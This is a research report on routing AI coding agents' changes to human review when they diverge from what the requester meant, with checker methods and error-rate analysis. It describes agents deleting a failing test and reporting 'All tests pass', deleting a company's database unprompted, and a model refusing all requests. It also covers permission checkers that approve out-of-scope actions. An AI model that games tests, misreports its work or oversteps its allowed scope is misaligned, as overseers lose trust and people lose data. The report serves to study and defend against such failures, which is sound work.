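# Escalating AI-written software changes to human review when they diverge from the author's intent

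## What the rule compares and what it decides

Software teams now give many programming tasks to coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. The result can depart from the request without looking wrong. One response is an escalation rule, under which a team compares the agent's output with what the requester meant and sends outputs that differ enough to a person, who decides what happens to them. The rest go through with less human attention or none.

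Here, the author of a change is the person whose purpose it should serve, even if an AI system wrote every line. The author's intent is what that person wants the change to achieve, including limits on what it may modify. Divergence is any difference between that intent and what the AI system produced. Some researchers call it drift, mismatch or inconsistency.

### From a request to a change

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that carries out the model's instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop between the two in OpenAI's agent Codex. The program puts the developer's request into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the developer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it returns a tool request, the program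 runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a closing message instead. The main product is usually the edited code, as Bolin points out, but the closing message ends the loop whether or not the code matches the request.

The agent chooses most of the steps between the request and the result. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, all without the developer specifying these steps. Delegation would be pointless if the developer had to specify everything, but the agent can guess wrong whenever it fills a gap. In a long session, the program also compresses the conversation to save space, and according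 to the guide, detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop maintains its payment client, the software that sends charges to a payment company. Charges sometimes fail because the network drops, so the developer asks a coding agent to make the client resend failed charges and give up after three attempts. The agent adds the retries but leaves out the limit. An existing test now fails, and the agent deletes it. It then writes this description: "Adds automatic retries for failed payment requests. All tests pass." Both statements are true, but the agent doesn't mention the missing limit or the deleted test. In an outage, the client would keep resending the same charge until service returned.

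### What ordinary review does, and why it is short of time

In most organisations, developers propose changes to the shared codebase instead of editing it directly. A proposed change, also called a diff, shows the lines it would add and remove. A change submitted with a description for review is a pull request. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains that reviewers can comment on it, approve it or ask for changes. A project's administrators can require approval before anyone merges it into the codebase. Google says that almost every change there needs the approval of a second engineer, who confirms that other people can understand the code and that it "does what the author claims it does". An owner of the relevant part of the codebase must also agree.

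So reviewers already compare code with its purpose in ordinary review. But they learn the purpose mostly from the description, which used to come from the person who had that purpose in mind. In the payment case, the agent wrote both the code and the description. A reviewer who compares them will find retries in both but no sign of the limit that should be there, and the deleted test will look like any other edit in the list.

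Reviewers are also struggling to keep up. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. On other questions, each put to a few hundred people, 60% said they met oversized changes more often than before (13% said less often), and 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to (19% said less often). These are impressions from the roughly 9% of invited developers who responded, so they are better evidence that the strain is widespread than of its exact size.

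Salesforce's internal figures support this. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that the company's code volume grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, while the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. They take this to mean that reviewers had stopped engaging with those changes.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found practitioners sharply divided on whether review is the bottleneck. They also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review, in a sample of public GitHub projects, fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. This is good for oversight, but it means more reviewing. Handing part of the work to AI reviewers doesn't seem to be enough,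 since Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. Selective review is appealing because it lets people look hardest at the changes most likely to need them, and divergence from the author's intent is one way to pick out those changes.

### The five parts of a rule

An escalation rule needs a record of intent, an output, a checker, a threshold and a route to a person.

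The record of intent is the text used to represent what the author meant. For the payment client, it could be the request, with its limit of three attempts. The output might be the code, the description or a single command the agent is about to run. The checker is the program or model that compares the two. Here it might report that the change adds retries, sets no limit and removes a test. The threshold determines whether such a finding stops the change. A team might allow a stray formatting edit but stop any change that removes a test. The route determines who reviews the flagged change. The author could immediately say whether they wanted the test removed, while an engineer responsible for payments could better judge the effect of endless retries.

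Each part can fail while the others work. If the developer had the limit in mind but never wrote it down, even a perfect checker would find nothing missing. If the threshold is too lax, the change isn't escalated even when the checker finds a problem. And a correct flag doesn't help if the reviewer approves the change without reading it.

### Omissions, unrequested changes and bugs

The missing limit is an omission, meaning that something the author requested is absent or wrong. The deleted test is an unrequested change. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, which describes Meta's ARCTIC system for measuring divergence. In their scheme, failures to follow instructions are undesirable by definition and include solving the wrong problem, ignoring a stated constraint and leaving out required work. Unrequested changes can be helpful,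 such as adding a missing check for empty values, or undesirable, such as changing sensitive files and giving the reviewer more to read.

Finding omissions and finding unrequested changes require different searches. To find omissions, a checker has to look for each requested item in the change. To find unrequested changes, it has to look for the part of the request that called for each edit. A checker that only ticks off the items in the request will miss an unrequested edit, such as a deleted test. Unwanted additions are a familiar nuisance to reviewers. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described regularly asking authors about AI-assisted changes, "do we mean to do that?", and the answer was often no.

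Strictly speaking, a helpful addition such as a harmless safety check diverges from the author's intent, but a reviewer may not want to stop work to look at it. Maddila and colleagues do not count beneficial additions against a change. This spares the reviewer the interruption but leaves a model to judge which additions are beneficial.

Divergence is also different from an ordinary bug, because code can do what was requested and still be faulty. Another developer in the interviews recalled an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but introduced a fault in how people view their mail, which the team noticed only after adding the code. Better testing could have exposed that fault. But suppose the agent had written flawless retry logic, with a limit of three, and put it in the software that handles refunds. Every test might pass, and someone would have to compare the code with the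 request to see that the retries are in the wrong place.

The line between a bug and a divergence from intent is blurry, because anyone who asks for retry logic presumably wants it to work, and in that sense every bug defeats the author's intent. A rough test is whether someone who had never seen the request could find the fault. They could see that a program crashes, but they couldn't know from the code alone that the retry limit should have been three. The payment client's endless retries are both a bug and a divergence, since an experienced engineer would object to them on general grounds and they also break an explicit instruction.

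### Before an action runs, or before a change is merged

A team can apply the rule just before the agent runs a command or when the finished change is waiting to be merged.

The main reason to check early is that some actions cannot be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can go back, but Anthropic notes that this does not work for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. If the agent in the payment case had tested its new code on the live payment service, it would have charged real cards, and restoring the files would not have reversed the charges. Some coding agents have permission checkers that review actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one and lists past incidents of the kind it is meant to prevent, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate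 lines of work on the code) from a remote server.

A check at this stage judges one step at a time. It can stop a command that nobody asked for, but it is poorly suited to finding omissions, since an agent that has not yet added the limit may be about to do so. A check on the finished change can establish that the limit is missing. It can also take longer. The agent has to wait for a verdict on its command, whereas Salesforce's review tool, according to Appajodu and Boyapati, can take up to five minutes over a large pull request because it works in the background. A team can also check at both points. In the payment case, an early check could catch the deletion of the test as it happens, and a later one could catch the missing limit.

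### Four outcomes and their names

Suppose that a team runs a checker on 1,000 changes, of which 50 really diverge from what their authors wanted. The numbers are invented.

| | Change diverges from intent | Change matches intent |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | Correct flag: 40 | False alarm: 95 |
| Checker does not flag it | Miss: 10 | Correct pass: 855 |

A false alarm is an output that matches the intent but that the checker flags or blocks. A miss is a divergent output that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all outputs that diverge, before any checking, and here it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really diverge:

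precision = correct flags / (correct flags + false alarms) = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

So about seven in ten flagged changes are false alarms that waste a reviewer's time. These 95 false alarms are only 10% of the 950 matching changes, and someone who sees only that 10% will think much better of the checker than the people who have to read its flags. Precision also falls when the base rate falls, because the same checker then has fewer diverging changes to find and more matching changes to flag by mistake.

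Sorting changes into the table's columns requires knowing what the author meant. In research, someone often works this out afterwards. To test how well a model can infer intent, Maddila and colleagues had a team member write down the purpose of each of 121 changes, using the conversation with the agent and related documents. Errors in such labels cause errors in the counts of misses and false alarms.

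Published error rates are also easy to misread, because most papers report false positives and false negatives but don't agree on which is which. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked language models whether a program meets its written requirement, and they treat "yes" as the positive answer. Their false negative is therefore correct code that the model rejects, which this report calls a false alarm. Anthropic treats danger as the positive finding, so its false negative is a dangerous action that the checker lets through, which this report calls a miss. All the figures that follow use these two terms, whatever the original papers call them.

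## Recording what the author meant

A team can use several texts to record intent. Meta's ARCTIC system uses the conversation between developer and agent, the change's title, summary and test plan, any plan the agent wrote before starting, and linked documents such as tasks and product requirements. Maddila and colleagues distinguish intent from summary. For example, a summary might mention a new five-second timeout on a call to an outside service, while the intent is to keep the application from hanging when that service stops responding.

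### What each source leaves out

The prompt comes straight from the author, but people write prompts expecting the agent to fill in the gaps. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, sorts users by behavior. One type, the "Vague Requester", gives broad instructions and leaves every implementation decision to the agent. These prompts contain a goal and hardly any limits, so a checker would struggle to call anything the agent did a divergence, even if the author would object to it.

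A ticket, an entry in a team's task tracker, usually describes a problem. Often someone other than the author wrote it, before anyone had chosen a solution. Maddila and colleagues expect tickets to be most useful for bug fixes, and requirement documents and plans to matter more for new features. But a requirement document usually covers a whole feature, and a single change may build only part of it. If the checker treats the whole document as the intent, it will report work the author had scheduled for later as missing.

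A plan is more specific, but the agent wrote it, so it shows how the agent understood the request. It is good evidence of the author's intent if the author read and corrected it, but not if the author approved it without checking. In the payment example, the faulty change would look complete when compared with a plan that said "add retries" and set no limit.

The description attached to a finished change is an even weaker record of what the author meant. An agent writes it after the code, so it tends to match the code even where the code is wrong, as with the missing limit in the payment example.

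Maddila and colleagues guard against this circularity by hiding the code from the model that infers intent. If the model were given the code, it might infer that the author wanted whatever the code does. Hiding the code helps only partly, because the model still reads the title, the summary and the agent's replies, and the agent may have written all of these after finishing the code. A team could also leave out everything the agent wrote after its first edit, but this would lose some evidence of intent, since a developer's "yes, do that" can't be understood without the message it answers.

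### How well a model can infer intent

Maddila and colleagues used 121 AI-generated changes to compare two ways of getting Claude Opus 4.5 to find the purposes that a team member had listed. The first gave the model the available material in a single prompt. The second let it work in several steps, using tools to look for more context.

| | Single prompt | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred purposes that matched the list | 84.6% | 88.0% |
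| Listed purposes that the model found | 88.7% | 87.6% |
| F1 (combines the two; 1 is perfect) | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Tokens (chunks of text processed) per change | 8,089 | 52,191 |
| Seconds per change | 22.6 | 52.3 |

The multi-step method used more than six times as many tokens for a gain of 0.016 in F1. Maddila and colleagues suggest that the single prompt may be enough for many uses and that teams could reserve the multi-step method for complex changes, which seems right given these figures.

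The second row matters most for an escalation rule, because if a purpose is missing from the record, no later comparison can reveal that the agent left it out. Both methods missed more than a tenth of the listed purposes. The scoring may also have been lenient. Another model rated how similar each inferred purpose was to a listed one, and any score above 0.5 counted as a match. "Resend failed charges" could plausibly match "resend failed charges, at most three times", even though the limit is the part that went wrong.

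A deeper problem is that the team member compiled the answer list from the same kinds of material that the model read. The test can therefore measure how well a model reads the available record, but not how much of the author's intent was never recorded.

Meta also showed inferred intents to engineers during code review and let them respond with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of 112 ratings, 101 (90.2%) were positive. This is decent evidence that engineers rarely thought the summaries were wrong. But the count includes only engineers who chose to rate, and a thumbs-up is a quick reaction to the displayed text. An engineer can approve "make payment requests more reliable" without noticing that a limit is missing.

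### When nobody has stated the rule

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much permission checking depends on what the author leaves unsaid. The study ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key defined which objects each task was allowed to affect. The three products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised ones. There was no clear statistical evidence that the checkers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones.

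In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting files that belonged to someone else, and the checker approved. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned this. Most of the errors were of this kind. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands, so a careful human with the same information could only have guessed or asked.

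This explains why better models didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to a stronger model from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but this was because the stronger model refused every request that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

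More context didn't help reliably either. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure, and the models missed 58% of the out-of-scope ones. They missed 62% when they were also given the output of earlier commands, and 59% when details such as each object's owner were added to that. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the checker also has the rule that colleagues' files are off limits.

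Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request, an explicit statement of which objects the task may affect. It named the permitted environment, owner and component (or, for tasks on branches, which branches were protected). For instance, one statement allowed the deletion only of files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to the login component. The products' own checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

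| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, with scope statement | False alarms, original request | False alarms, with scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The figures for the original requests differ a little from those above because the checkers' verdicts vary from run to run. The same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions.)

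The two kinds of error rarely fall together, because a stricter checker usually catches more bad work but also blocks more good work. Here both fell because the checkers had the information they needed to tell good work from bad, not because they were stricter.

The statements also affected the agents. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with scope statements, none proposed an action that the answer key marked as out of scope. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks incomplete for an unrelated reason.

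Some errors remained even with the rule stated. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that can't see earlier output can't tell whose job it is. Under the common procedure, the models still missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations with the rule stated, and adding the earlier output cut this to 4%. Context therefore does help once the rule is stated. Codex's checker had a different problem. It rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run it rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. A team that wants its limits to hold has to make them override the risk rating.

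The experiment's main weakness is that Yang and colleagues derived the scope statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. The lower miss rates show what the checkers can do with a perfect record. Yang and colleagues didn't test the partial or mistaken statements that a busy developer would write. The tasks also come from a benchmark that leaves scope vague on purpose, so the 54–93% is not an estimate of the everyday miss rate.

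### Which gaps do the most harm

Few authors will write down everything, so it helps to know which omissions matter most. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderspecBench, a benchmark built around this question. It words each of 69 operations tasks in 32 ways, giving 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread. The correct action is the same for every wording of a task, and scripts check what the agent actually changed.

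Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of agent and model without human confirmation. The agents touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0–46.3% of all runs.

Vagueness about the target caused the largest drop in correct actions. With a fully named target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Vagueness about the action lowered that share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted about as often when damage could spread further, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems and 65.5% on contained ones.

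Most of these models were small, and all were outdated by late 2026, so the rates may be lower for current agents. Yang and colleagues still found the same pattern with newer models. Requests that named their target almost never led to an out-of-scope proposal, whereas 34–63% of requests that gave a range of tickets did. Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact target, which is also one of the easiest things an author can do.

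They cite a real case from April 2026, when PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the founder, Jer Crane, said a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credentials problem during a routine task and deleted the company's database and backups to fix it. The agent didn't ask for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and Crane confirmed two days after the incident that the company had its data back.

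Ji and colleagues treat this as a failure of scope because the task concerned the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but the instruction did not confine the agent to it. According to Crane, the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands without the user's explicit approval. If that is accurate, someone had written down at least one relevant rule but nothing enforced it, so scope may not have been the only failure. However, an explanation a model generates after the event deserves the same caution as a description it writes after finishing the code.

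### A scope statement for the payment client

The developer in the payment example could have added this to the request:

> Work only on the payment client and its tests, in the development environment. Resend a failed charge at most three times. You may add tests, but ask before changing or deleting an existing one. Do not edit code that belongs to other teams, and send nothing to the live payment service.

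A checker could now object to the deleted test, to retries in the refund software and to a trial run with real cards. The sentence about three attempts is a requirement, not strictly a limit on scope. It is needed because limits on what the agent may touch can expose unrequested changes but not omissions. For example, a change that stayed inside the payment client but resent charges forever would satisfy every other sentence.

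The text describes which code is permitted and doesn't list files, as the statements in Yang and colleagues' experiment did. A list would be out of date as soon as the agent needed a new test file. But a statement can still be too narrow. Suppose an existing test confirms that the client never resends a charge. If the new feature makes that test wrong, a flat ban on editing tests would raise a false alarm about a necessary edit. Asking before editing such a test is a reasonable compromise.

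Much of this text would be the same for every task on the payment client. A team can keep the shared rules in a permanent policy, so that the author writes only what is specific to the task. Someone then has to maintain the policy, and how well people do that is still untested.

### Asking the author first

The agent can also ask about gaps in the request before it starts. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed all the acceptance tests in 6% of tasks without questions, 49% with questions, and 75% when the model had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

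Those are large gains, but the conditions were favorable. The simulated client knew every requirement and never got tired, a second model checked its answers, and the agent was told to ask about critical details. Without this help, agents vary widely in how often they ask questions. In Ji and colleagues' test, one combination of model and surrounding program asked a question in 1.7% of runs and another in 44.5%. The program mattered as well as the model, since the same model asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but the size of the possible impact made little difference. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a missing target gives the agent something concrete to ask, such as which of four branches the user means. An agent that overlooks the need for a retry limit has nothing similar to ask about.

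*Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant information. One way to choose which questions to ask is to have a model write several programs for the same request and ask about the points where they behave differently. For the payment client, one program might stop after three attempts and another might never stop, which would prompt a question about the missing limit. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary questions. CONTRA's own method keeps only questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and uses each answer to decide whether to stop or what to ask next. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, it had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four agents tested.

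Asking the author beforehand interrupts them on tasks that might have gone well anyway. Flagging a finished change interrupts someone only when the checker finds a problem, but by then the agent has done the work, which is too late if it has deleted a database. The two methods also catch different errors. Li and colleagues had each agent answer questions about the requirements in a separate run. For 6–8% of requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but still delivered code that failed the tests for it. Asking beforehand would not expose those failures, but a check on the finished change might.

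In the same test, agents sometimes explained a requirement wrongly afterwards even when the client had fully disclosed it (3–6% of cases). Code for wrongly explained requirements passed its tests 34–68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 86–91% for correctly explained ones. This suggests a quick extra step, in which the author has the agent restate the requirements before it starts and corrects any mistakes. The corrected text would also be a better record for the checker than the original prompt.

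On this evidence, asking questions is most worthwhile when the target is unclear or the action is hard to undo. For a reversible change with a clear target, letting the agent work and checking the result afterward is probably better.

### When the author's intent changes

Early questions can't settle everything. In the real client conversations behind Li and colleagues' tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, sometimes presumably because the client had only just thought of them. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of people who program by conversing with a model, describes a creator who began with a diagram's layout, then adjusted its arrows, then asked for styling and animation, with each result influencing the next request. In one *SWE-chat* session, the user first wanted to hide a command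 and later decided to remove it entirely. A checker that compared the code only with the first request would flag the removal as unrequested.

Giving the checker the whole conversation doesn't solve the problem, because models are poor at working out which instructions still apply. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 125 tasks. The models completely solved 58–64% of the tasks when a single message contained the final request, but only 18–26% when they had to piece the same request together from a conversation full of revised and withdrawn instructions. Length wasn't the main cause of the drop. The average score was 0.778 for single messages, 0.734 for conversations with just as many turns but no revisions, and 0.469 for the matching conversations with revisions.

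The users were simulated and most of the tasks were short exercises in coding, mathematics and data handling, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary development work. But inferring intent from a long session poses the same difficulty for a model, and its mistakes would carry over to the checker.

Zhang and colleagues also tried remedies with one of the models. It scored 0.354 and 0.392 with two programs that compress the conversation, against 0.367 with no help. Adding a separate model that kept an updated list of current requirements raised the score to 0.467, and a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549. That is still far below 0.778, perhaps because the old conversation remained in view, so it would make sense to give a checker the current list without the history. The list format may not matter much, since Zhang and colleagues couldn't show that it beat a plain recap of similar cost.

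Who may change the list matters more. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of 120 scenarios in which something changes while the agent is working, includes authorised revisions of the goal and judges the agent by the requirements in force after the update. In the payment example, if the developer decides midway to allow five attempts instead of three, the record should be updated to five. The record should not change if the agent decides that the limit is unnecessary, because otherwise the agent could remove a divergence by rewriting the intent.

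Telling these cases apart after the fact is hard. When Maddila and colleagues studied how divergence changed between versions of the same change, they kept only pairs whose inferred intents a model scored above 0.8 for similarity. That is sensible in a study, but a rule in daily use has to handle the other pairs too. For those, the author could be shown the old and new versions of the intent and asked which one is right.

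## Describing the change in words and comparing it with the request

A record of intent is written in plain language and a change is written in code, so a checker needs a way to compare them. Meta's ARCTIC system uses back-translation, in which one model describes the finished change in plain language without seeing the request, and another compares that description with the intent.

Earlier work had already turned code back into words. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) presents a tool that converts a user's question about a table into code, then describes the code in words that the user can edit and run again. The tool leaves the user to compare the description with the request. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) test models without a user. A model describes some code and writes new code from its description, and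 it passes if the new code does the same thing as the old. ARCTIC can't use that test because the author's intent exists only in words, so there is no correct code to compare with.

### How ARCTIC scores a change

After one model has inferred the author's intent, a second model reads the code and writes a numbered list of what the code does. Maddila and colleagues hide the change's summary, its test plan and the record of the agent's session from this second model, because the inferred intent draws on those texts. A description that also drew on them would match the inferred intent more closely than it should.

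A third model receives the intent and the list in a single prompt. It judges whether the change meets each purpose fully, partly or not at all, and whether the change contains unrequested work that adds risk or gives reviewers more to read. It then gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, which falls into one of five bands.

| Band | Score | Requested work | Harmful unrequested changes |
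|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 0–10 | All done | None |
| Minor drift | 11–25 | All done | Trivial deviations only |
| Moderate drift | 26–50 | Mostly done, some of it partly | Noticeable |
| Significant drift | 51–75 | Only some done | Substantial, adding risk |
| Major drift | 76–100 | None done | Severe, such as deleted functionality |

In the three worst bands, a problem in either of the last two columns is enough.

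For the payment client, the inferred intent might be "1. Resend charges that fail because the network drops. 2. Give up after three attempts." The description of the code might be "1. Resends a payment request when it fails. 2. Deletes a test of failed payments." The third model should find one purpose met, one unmet and a risky deletion that wasn't requested. That fits significant drift, though a more lenient model could treat the three-attempt limit as a detail of a partly finished task and choose moderate drift. The model that describes the code is not given the sentence "All tests pass", which someone doing an ordinary review would probably read before opening the code.

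The comparison takes more than matching words. In the timeout example from Maddila and colleagues, the third model would have to determine whether "adds a five-second timeout" achieves "keep the application from hanging". It also has to combine two kinds of divergence in one score. A score of 60 could mean that half the work is missing, or that the agent did all of it but also rewrote something it should have left alone. A reviewer would need the list of unmet purposes and unrequested changes as well as the score.

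### When the description of the code is wrong

The only sign that the retry limit is missing is that the description doesn't mention one. This is evidence only if the model would have mentioned a limit had the code contained one.

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, measured how closely a model's descriptions follow the code. They made 150 small edits to 50 short human-written programs, with each edit changing what the program did, and asked a model to explain the code before and after. A person then judged the edit recognisable from the two explanations in 49.3% of cases with GPT-4 and 85.3% with GPT-5.2.

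Some of the failed explanations were too general to show the edit, and others described what such code normally does. For example, the researchers edited a function called "get_min" so that it returned the last item in a collection, and GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. This kind of error could hide the fault in the payment client, since retry code normally has a limit and a model might mention one that isn't there. GPT-5.2 did worst on edits that removed, repeated or moved a statement. Its explanations reflected 76% of those edits, compared with 92% of edits to a value.

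These programs were mostly single functions. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that run several tasks at once. Khatib and colleagues did not repeat that test with GPT-5.2. ARCTIC's job is easier in one respect, because its model reads a diff, which marks the changed lines, while the models in the experiment read a whole program with no sign that anyone had edited it. Models have also improved since GPT-5.2. The 85.3% is therefore a poor guide to ARCTIC's error rate, but the two kinds of failure are worth looking for when a team tests its checker.

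### Why helpful additions don't raise the score

Maddila and colleagues penalise an unrequested change only if it is risky or clearly out of scope. The main argument for this is that agents make many unrequested changes, and many of them are useful.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 changes in which GitHub's Copilot agent, running one of 18 models, had solved its task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally solved the problem. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. The added tests caught 68.1% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the new code, while the project's existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. About four in five of the agents' changes edited a test file, so a checker that penalised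 every addition would penalise most of these changes.

Extra code is harder to judge. The researchers removed one block of changed code at a time and reran the task's tests. In the average change, 11% of the blocks could each be removed without making the tests fail. Of the removable blocks they examined further, 89% altered the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on some inputs or suppressing one.

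Even a simple check for empty values may not clearly help. Suppose the agent adds one to the payment client, so that the client skips any charge without a customer number. This prevents a crash but could let an order go out unpaid. The scoring model works from the description, which might be only "adds a check for empty customer numbers". To judge the addition properly, it would need information about what happens to a skipped charge and whether the author would prefer the crash.

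Agents are not good at this judgement even when they can see the code. Goel and colleagues asked each model to justify every edit in its finished change and drop any it couldn't justify. The models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. Unneeded code isn't always unwanted, though. By the removal test, about 14% of the average developer-written change was unneeded, slightly more than in the agents' changes.

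The problem probably gets worse as tasks get longer. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, code made up 58% of the extra edits. A team that builds features this way could keep ARCTIC's scoring but also show the author a list of every addition, including those the model considered helpful.

### The benchmark of 118 changes

To test the scoring, Maddila and colleagues had people place 118 changes in the five bands, using the same rubric as the model. They chose the changes so that each band had between 18 and 31. The model picked the same band as the people for 64.4% of the changes, and its score differed from theirs by 10.31 points on average.

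The headline result is a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.907. Kappa measures how much better two sets of ratings agree than they would by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the quadratic version, each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two bands, so a rating one band off counts 1 and a rating two bands off counts 4. The published results imply that the model was right on 76 changes, one band off on 40 and two bands off on 2. The observed disagreement is therefore 40 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 48. Shuffling the model's ratings at random among the changes would give a disagreement of about 515, so the score is 1 − 48/515 = 0.907.

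So the model rarely made a large error, but kappa also depends on the mix of changes. Chance disagreement is high here because the benchmark has many changes at both ends of the scale. In a normal week, most changes might be well aligned. Chance disagreement would then be much lower, and the same number of small errors would produce a lower kappa.

Agreement was much weaker in the middle of the scale. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall for each band. Recall is the share of changes belonging in a band that the model put there, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

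| Band | Placed here by people | Placed here by the model | Placed here by both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 24 | 21 | 20 | 0.889 |
| Minor drift | 18 | 24 | 14 | 0.667 |
| Moderate drift | 20 | 21 | 7 | 0.341 |
| Significant drift | 25 | 19 | 9 | 0.409 |
| Major drift | 31 | 33 | 26 | 0.812 |

The payment change would fall in one of the two bands where the model did worst. Maddila and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the fuzzy boundary between moderate and significant drift. That is plausible, but they don't report how often two people agreed on the band, so it's hard to tell how much of the error comes from the rubric and how much from the model.

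To choose a cut-off for escalation, a team needs to know how many divergent changes it would miss and how many good ones it would flag. Maddila and colleagues give neither figure for any cut-off, but their other results put limits on both. If a team flagged every change scoring 26 or more, the checker would miss 6–8 of the 76 changes with moderate drift or worse and wrongly flag 3–5 of the other 42. With a cut-off of 51, it would miss 9–11 of the 56 it should flag and wrongly flag 5–7 of the other 62. These error rates are lower than the middle rows of the table suggest, because confusing moderate with significant drift does no harm when the rule flags both.

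However, the benchmark can't be used to predict the checker's precision in daily use. At the lower cut-off, about 95% of the flags on the benchmark would be correct, but 64% of its changes had moderate drift or worse. Suppose that share is 5% in daily use and the error rates stay the same. Among 1,000 changes, the checker would correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag about 70 to 115, so its precision would be roughly 30–40%.

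Even that estimate is uncertain, because the error rates probably wouldn't stay the same. Most of the false alarms came from changes with minor drift, which might be rarer in practice than perfectly aligned ones. Of the 24 perfectly aligned changes, the checker would have flagged two at most and possibly none. At those rates, 950 such changes would produce anywhere from hardly any false alarms to about 80. Meta has used the scores in live code review, but a team elsewhere would need to label a sample of its own ordinary changes to estimate the checker's precision there.

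### Comparing a pull request's description with its code

A much cheaper check ignores the request and asks only whether the description of a pull request fits its code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, applied such a check to 23,247 closed pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. It needs no language model. It combines three scores between 0 and 1:

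s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

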